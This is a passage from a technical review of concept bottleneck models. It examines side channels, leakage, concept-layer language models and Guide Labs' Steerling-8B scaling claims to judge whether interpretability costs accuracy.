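where $r$ is the residual's contribution and $a_j c_j$ is that of concept $j$. The residual is itself a sum over many hidden dimensions. If two of them contribute 5 and −4.5, they count as 0.5, while two concepts with the same contributions count as 9.5. The formula therefore tends to understate how much the residual does, and adding another concept can lower $I$ even if the concept is redundant.

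CT-CBM's final model keeps the bottleneck intact and uses few concepts. It loses interpretability mainly in its concept scores. Concept detection is between 51% and 63%, so a reader can't be confident that a text that scores high for a concept contains it.

### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model keeps the named scores but gives the label predictor more than one number per concept. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe how it works. For each concept $i$, the network computes a score $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and two vectors from the input, one for the concept being present and one for it being absent. It then mixes them:

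$$z_i = c_i\, z_i^{+} + (1 - c_i)\, z_i^{-}.$$

A second network predicts the label from all the mixed vectors. People can intervene by changing $c_i$ from 0 to 1, which replaces one vector with the other. But the vectors are computed from the input and can encode anything in it, so two birds with $c_i = 1$ for "red wing" can have very different vectors $z_i^+$.

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on this extra content. They trained both kinds of model on CUB with majority-vote labels, then fitted a linear probe on the concept scores alone.

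| Model | Own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (joint) | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept embeddings | 76.9% | 69.7% |

The embeddings raised accuracy by 4.3 points, but their concept scores were barely more informative than the bottleneck's. A probe on the embeddings reached 75.0%, so they held most of the information missing from the scores. When each photograph had its own concept labels, the difference between the embedding model's accuracy and the accuracy from its concept scores alone grew to 15 points. The audit has no unconstrained baseline, but even with embeddings, the model's accuracy was 5.6 points lower than that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, which had a different architecture.

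### Side channels

Embeddings and the residual in CT-CBM's training are both side channels. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets, but noted that it may also carry information about the concepts. If a person changes "red wing" from yes to no, the side channel may still carry the evidence of a red wing.

According to Debot and Marra, models with a side channel can often match an ordinary network regardless of the concept set. To measure what this does to interpretability, they run each model in two modes. The default mode uses the side channel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces the side channel's content with a value that doesn't depend on the input, so only the concepts can distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes agree:

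$$\text{SIS} = \Pr\big[\hat y_{\text{default}}(x) = \hat y_{\text{bottleneck}}(x)\big].$$

Disabling the side channel can lower accuracy by at most $1 - \text{SIS}$, since accuracy can only change where predictions do. A model with 90% accuracy and an SIS of 95% would still be at least 85% accurate without the side channel. Estimating SIS requires a fairly large test set. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 examples has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula they use gives about 56% to 64%.

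Models trained only for accuracy had low scores even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits' identities, which are sufficient for the task. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a network from using a side channel it doesn't need, so completing the concept set won't by itself make the model rely on the concepts.

Debot and Marra therefore add a penalty on the difference between the two modes' predictions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they inspected a model that combined concepts and side channel in a linear layer. The most accurate version with the penalty scored 84.75% and the most accurate without it scored 84.94%, so the penalty raised the number of errors by about 1%. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Raising the SIS further lowers accuracy more.

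The form of the label predictor also matters. Suppose the label is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts have a completeness score of 1 because a flexible network can compute the label from them. A linear layer can't, so it needs the side channel to supply combinations such as "the first but not the second". On the digit task, models with linear predictors were very inaccurate unless they depended on the side channel. A neural predictor was accurate without depending on it, but a reader can't follow how it combines the concepts.

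### Conversion without a change in accuracy

A more recent approach starts from a trained network and keeps its predictions unchanged, so the accuracy gap is zero by construction. Wang, Popel and Sulam (2025), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Zero Performance Loss*, learn an invertible map from the network's latent space to a space of concepts and write each prediction as a weighted sum of the concepts. People can also change a concept and see how the prediction changes.

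A small linear example shows why an invertible map to concepts loses nothing. Suppose a network's score for a class is $3z_1 + z_2$, and the map defines two concepts as $c_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$. The score is exactly $2c_1 + c_2$. The same rewriting works for any invertible map, whether or not the concepts match their names, so preserving the network's accuracy is no evidence that the explanation is right.

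An invertible map must also preserve all the information in the latent space, including information that people have no name for. The concept space therefore isn't a bottleneck in the original sense, and its coordinates must contain the unnamed information. Wang, Popel and Sulam report explanations comparable to those of other concept models. As with an ordinary concept bottleneck, a separate test is needed to determine whether each score reflects only the named concept.

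### Leakage

Even without a side channel, a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and a network gives "red wing" a raw score of 2 for the first and 4 for the second. These scores correspond to probabilities of 88% and 98%, so a reader sees the same correct prediction, that the bird has red wings, for both species. The label predictor can still tell them apart by checking whether the score is above 3.

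The concept loss does little to prevent this. It requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept (*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025), but the unit can contain more. A small $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its results depend heavily on $\lambda$. In one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. With better-aligned concepts, correcting two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

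Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between 2 and 4, but in Saralajew and colleagues' audit on CUB, it lowered the accuracy recoverable from a bottleneck's scores only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Majority-vote labels give each species a unique combination of attributes, so a network can recognise the species from any cue and then report that species' attributes. The concept accuracy suggests that this happens. The models matched the majority-vote labels about 95% of the time, although those labels agree with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so the models must have predicted attributes that are not visible.

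Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image could influence each concept score. They trained these models on the concepts alone and measured species accuracy with a probe on the scores.

| Region available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
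| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell close to the 37.5% achievable from the true annotations. It fell partly because a small patch leaves out useful evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and changing the network may have had other effects. Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, which shows that training on the label can distort the concepts.

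Small patches didn't guarantee that the model used the right evidence either. When it was trained on majority-vote labels, its scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. It often relied on the head, which is the best guide to the species. Training on labels for each photograph raised the figure to 46%.

Some researchers accept part of this leakage, because extra information in the scores may be the only way to make an accurate prediction when the concept set is incomplete. Saralajew and colleagues agree that researchers needn't remove all of it, but want them to identify it before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. This matters most to someone who intends to correct the model. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, correcting it to match the beak in the image won't have the intended effect.

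### Similar accuracy, different concepts

Many newer bottlenecks avoid human annotation by using a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches any phrase. They may use thousands of concepts, and most add a sparsity constraint so that only a few are active for each image. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared such methods and found that some with similar accuracy differed greatly in how correct their active concepts were. In the settings they studied, there was often a trade-off between high accuracy and correct concepts.

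Standard concept accuracy can hide this. If an image has 5 of 100 possible concepts, a model that reports no concepts is 95% accurate. Panousis and Marcos instead measure precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the image. A model that uses ten concepts for an image, four of them correct, has a precision of 40%, however well it predicts the label. Their Clarity score combines precision with sparsity and label accuracy. In their human study, the score matched people's trust in the models more closely than any of its three parts did alone.

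Including label accuracy in the score makes it less useful for measuring a trade-off, because a rise in accuracy can offset a fall in precision. Precision alone is better to compare with the accuracy gap, but it depends on reliable annotations, which are hard to obtain, as CUB shows.

### Can interpretability and accuracy rise together?

In *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They took image networks trained only for accuracy, projected each representation onto a library of concepts, set the weaker concept scores to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining scores. Their interpretability score is the share of the original accuracy that this classifier keeps, averaged over different levels of sparsity. It resembles the completeness score but doesn't correct for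 guessing.

More accurate networks generally retained a larger share of their original accuracy. On ImageNet, a large transformer (ViT-L) fell from 88.0% to 86.9% when predicting from concepts, while a smaller one (ViT-B) fell from 80.6% to 78.5%. A concept layer on top of a strong pre-trained representation may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, which is good evidence that the accuracy lost to interpretability is not fixed.

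But the score can't detect leakage, because it counts all the label information in the concept scores, whatever they are supposed to mean. The text library for ImageNet had 4,751 concepts, more than the number of dimensions in the representations, so projecting onto them can preserve all the information before any scores are set to zero. The positive correlation is therefore between accuracy and how compactly a network's information fits into a set of concept directions. Panousis and Marcos instead measured whether the concepts were correct, so the two results don't contradict each other.

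Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to increase a simplified version of their score, and accuracy rose. ResNet-50 went from 75.7% to 77.4% on ImageNet, while three newer networks gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. This training used unnamed directions that the network learned itself. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the extra classifier raised accuracy to 76.6% with no sparsity and 77.1% with the best sparsity setting, so about two thirds of the gain came without sparsity. The comparison was with the original pre-trained network, but a network given the same additional training without the extra classifier would have been a fairer baseline.

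## Concept layers in language models and the effect of scale

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of options, compared with 200 species for a bird classifier, and no list of named concepts covers everything that choice depends on. Researchers who put concept layers into language models therefore usually add a side channel of unnamed units. Training a large language model both with and without the concept layer is very expensive, so researchers usually have to estimate the accuracy loss at that size from smaller models.

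### Classifying text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turn a pretrained language model into a concept bottleneck, which they call a CB-LLM. Classifying text needs no unnamed units, and the method has five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. The four datasets got between 208 and 476 concepts each.
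2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, scores every training text against every concept.
3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model and a new concept layer train to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from the concept layer.

The table compares the result with RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

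| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

With the correction, the accuracy gap was at most 0.6 points, and on two datasets the CB-LLM did slightly better than the baseline. Without it, the CB-LLM made about two to three times as many errors as the baseline.

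The correction uses the class label, though. A positive review containing a complaint about the price gets a target of zero for "overpriced", because ChatGPT listed that concept under the negative class. The unit is therefore trained to stay inactive when the concept appears in a positive review. This is a form of leakage caused by the training targets. The uncorrected scores avoid the problem but are noisier, so the true loss of accuracy from using these concepts probably lies between the values in the two columns.

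Human raters would have had trouble noticing this. They gave the corrected units an average of 4.12 out of 5 for how well each concept matched the texts that activated it most, compared with 2.75 for a rival method. But they saw only texts with high activation, and the correction causes problems in texts where a concept is present but its unit is inactive.

### Generating text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues start from Llama3-8B and place an unnamed layer beside the concept layer. Both feed the final layer, which predicts the next token. The concepts are only the dataset's labels, such as the four news categories in AG News, so the unnamed layer has to supply nearly all the other information needed for the prediction.

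The final layer could then ignore the concepts and rely on this side channel. To discourage that, a small classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while the unnamed layer trains to make the classifier's answer as uncertain as possible. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{token}} + L_{\text{detect}} + L_{\text{entropy}} + \lambda R(W).$$

The first two terms reward correct predictions of concepts and next tokens. $L_{\text{detect}}$ trains the classifier, $L_{\text{entropy}}$ trains the unnamed layer to make the classifier fail, and $R(W)$ keeps the weights from concepts to tokens sparse.

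The concept layer's accuracy in identifying the topic or sentiment of a text was within 0.6 points of that of a Llama3-8B fine-tuned for the task. Training against the classifier also made the concepts much more useful for controlling the model's output. When Sun and colleagues switched on one concept's unit and generated text, the text belonged to the intended class 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without this training.

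Fluency is harder to judge. Sun and colleagues had each model generate text freely and measured the text's perplexity under the original Llama3-8B. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 13.0 on Yelp, from 12.5 to 18.3 on AG News and from 84.7 to 116.2 on SST2, and it fell from 41.5 to 37.6 on DBpedia. The researchers call these values similar because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. The Yelp figures differ by 0.68 nats, which would be an enormous gap if they measured the models' own loss. But they measure how well the original Llama3-8B predicts the text, and dull, repetitive text would score well. The experiment didn't measure the models' own loss on held-out text, so it doesn't show the cost for language modelling itself.

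### The three parts of Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained language models from scratch with a concept layer and measured their held-out loss. The largest, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Before training, an automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of the training text with 33,732 named concepts. The model also has 101,196 unlabelled "unknown" concepts, whose meanings it learned during training.

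The concept layer sits just before the output and splits the hidden state $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of known concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its learned direction. The unknown concepts work the same way, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score of a token $y$ is the sum of three contributions:

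$$h^\top W_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Training combines the language-modelling loss with three others:

- The **concept loss** compares the known concepts with the labels. A label covers a chunk of text, about 110 tokens on average, and doesn't say which tokens express the concept. The model's probability for the chunk is therefore $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$, the chance that concept $c$ appears at least once. An activation of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens gives 0.63, and so does an activation of 0.63 on a single token.
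- The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown concepts to supply what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct known concepts.
- The **independence loss** penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones already encode.

The reconstruction and independence losses update only the small network that computes the unknown concepts, so in pretraining they do not directly affect the rest of the model. Dropout does affect the rest of the model, because it randomly removes part of the residual and so discourages the output layer from depending on it. Training also affects it by sometimes replacing the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones to limit leakage.

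In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the replacement improved interpretability without changing loss or benchmark scores. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens it promoted. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 when training kept replacing half of the predictions, but leveled off near 2.6 when the replacement was gradually phased out.

### What the residual adds

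The three parts always sum to $h$, so the finished model's output layer receives the same vector as it would without a concept layer. The constraint blocks no information and affects the model only by influencing training, so a small loss of performance is less surprising here than it would be in a true bottleneck. The decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues say, but as with an invertible map to concepts, it would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless.

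Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual. Its validation loss ended well above that of the model with the residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of the improvement over guessing, for a completeness score of roughly 0.55. The researchers judged the penalty too large and kept the residual.

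This result is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier account. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a concept layer with no residual and compared it with ordinary models at three sizes. They reported nearly overlapping accuracy curves and called interpretability "a fixed tax".

A design change may explain the difference. To save memory, the newer version factors the matrix of unknown directions into two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 256. Every possible $\hat{u}$ then lies in a 256-dimensional subspace, while $h$ has 2,304 dimensions in the test model and 4,096 in Steerling-8B. The known concepts add only a few more directions for any one token, so without a residual the output layer would lose access to most of the space of $h$. With a residual, the thin matrices did not reduce performance, but they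 lowered the concepts' share of the output from about 90% to 80%.

### The scaling sweep

To find out whether the cost grows, Madsen and colleagues trained two families of autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right, and two of diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens and can generate several at once, as Steerling-8B does. One family of each type had the concept layer. For each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, fitted a curve through the losses and took its lowest point. They then fitted a power law without a floor to these points. The table gives the exponents from this fit and the loss floor from a separate one.

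| Family | Loss exponent | Exponent for best model size | Fitted floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.060 | 0.528 | 1.86 |
| Autoregressive, with concepts | 0.070 | 0.621 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.632 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 0.503 | 1.94 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the shift in exponents as "a small, fixed per-backbone offset" and conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. They plot the losses of all four families but give no numbers for the gaps between them, so readers can only estimate the offset, in nats or in compute, by eye.

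The range of compute budgets is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. It runs from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. Models with and without concepts overlap at only three budgets, roughly $10^{19}$, $3 \times 10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$, so the direct comparison covers a factor of ten. Models of every size and family used the same peak learning rate. Tuning the training recipe for each family, as Chen and colleagues do for their architectures, might widen or narrow the gaps.

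### Is the cost fixed?

The compute multiplier is the same at every budget only if the two loss exponents are equal, and even a small difference between them changes it a lot.

Suppose that the baseline's loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$ and the constrained model's as $C^{-0.049}$, with the same coefficient and with $C$ counted in single operations. The constrained model matches the baseline when its compute $C'$ satisfies $(C')^{0.049} = C^{0.050}$, so the multiplier is

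$$m = \frac{C'}{C} = C^{\,0.050/0.049 - 1} \approx C^{0.0204}.$$

The multiplier would be about 2.6 at $10^{20}$ operations and 3.1 at $10^{24}$. Different coefficients would change both values but not their ratio, so the multiplier would still grow by about a fifth. A multiplier of 3.1 is far below the 100 to 1,000 that Gao and colleagues estimate for weight-sparse transformers, but it would triple the compute for a large training run. The sweep couldn't detect this growth, because the 90% confidence intervals on its loss exponents extend 0.002 to 0.004 on either side of the estimates.

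The measured exponents moved in the opposite direction by much more than 0.001. Taken literally, the autoregressive exponents imply that the multiplier shrinks by a factor of 1.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. If it were 2 at $10^{20}$ operations, it would be about 1 at $10^{22}$. Beyond that, training would take less compute with the concept layer than without it.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, which use the same concept library as the large ones. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore do unusually badly for their compute, and the curve looks steep because this handicap shrinks as models grow. The fitted loss floors point to the same distortion, since they are about 0.7 nats lower with the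 concept layer, and a constraint can't make text more predictable.

The concept layer also has no consistent effect on the exponent for the best model size, which rises in the autoregressive pair and falls in the diffusion pair. However, an appendix gives the exponent for the diffusion model with the concept layer as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in the table. If 0.686 is correct, the exponent rises in both pairs.

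The sweep is thus good evidence that the accuracy penalty doesn't grow quickly at small scale, but the fitted exponents can't establish what happens at large scale. The shrinking overhead also depends on the library staying the same size, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of weights, each as long as the hidden state, so at Steerling-8B's width, a million known concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

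### Predicting the loss of the 8B model

Madsen and colleagues extrapolated their fit for diffusion models with concepts to $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the compute used for Steerling-8B. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. They present the 0.11-nat error as a success, which is reasonable for an extrapolation by a factor of about 250. A power law without a floor was off by 0.47 nats.

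But an error of 0.11 nats is large compared with the effect in question. At the sweep's exponent of 0.072, it corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute, and probably more, because the curve flattens at larger budgets. A concept layer could require that much more compute at 8 billion parameters, and the prediction would be too imprecise to show it. Some of the error may have other causes, such as a masking schedule that became too aggressive late in training and lowered several benchmark scores.

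The fit used only models with the concept layer, so even a more accurate prediction would not have shown how much the layer reduces accuracy. It tests whether these models' loss is predictable, which could be true whether the reduction is large or small. Measuring the reduction requires an unconstrained baseline at 8 billion parameters, and Guide Labs has not reported one.

### Comparison with other 8B models

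Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, rather than with a matched baseline. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the six models' average of 57.8%. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), described its performance as within range of models trained on 2 to 7 times more data. The later paper uses compute instead of data and gives a range of 2 to 16 times.

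Steerling-8B used less compute than any of the peers and scored higher on average than two of them, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). That lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which Steerling-8B scored 44.4%, LLaMA2 13.1% and DeepSeek 17.4%. Without GSM8K, the averages are 52.9% for Steerling-8B, 54.0% for LLaMA2 and 54.6% for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B scored only 14.0% on GSM8K before a final stage of training on a mixture with more mathematics and code.

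Differences in data can therefore outweigh any plausible effect of the concept layer. Most of the peers are also autoregressive, while this model uses diffusion, so the comparison can't separate accuracy lost to the concept layer from accuracy lost to diffusion. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size, but not how much better the same model would have been without one.

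### How much of the output the concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with compute in the sweep. The table compares the values projected for Steerling-8B with the measured values.

| Measure | Projected | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
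| Concepts' share of the output (higher is better) | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept's name and its tokens, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The share of the output is the most relevant to the cost, because a model that leans on its residual avoids the constraint. It is the size of the two concept contributions divided by the size of all three:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}.$$

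The residual accounts for the other 12.4%. This figure can understate the residual's importance, much as the stopping rule of Bhan and colleagues does. If the known concepts contribute 6, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1, the concepts get a share of 92%, yet the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. The formula also counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from concepts named before training.

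The concept loss is hard to interpret for a different reason. Its small size suggests that it is averaged over all 33,732 known concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one chunk. If a typical chunk contained ten concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027, so a loss of 0.002 may be only a modest improvement on no detection. Precision, which Panousis and Marcos recommend for image models, would be more informative.

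All these figures come from Guide Labs, and there seems to be no independent evaluation yet. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training a layer to match labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The company's steering tests partly address this concern. Before the final training stage, adding a concept's direction to the hidden state raised the concept's presence in the generated text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale of 0 to 2, which shows that the directions affect the output. But about a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength tried, and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than steering. The final stage trained the model to respond to steering and improved both scores, with little change in benchmark accuracy in a smaller test.

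Protein language models with concept bottlenecks might offer a second case, in a field where the important properties are easier to list. But according to Madsen and colleagues, the existing ones are much smaller than Steerling-8B and have far fewer concepts, so they can't show whether its results hold for another large model.
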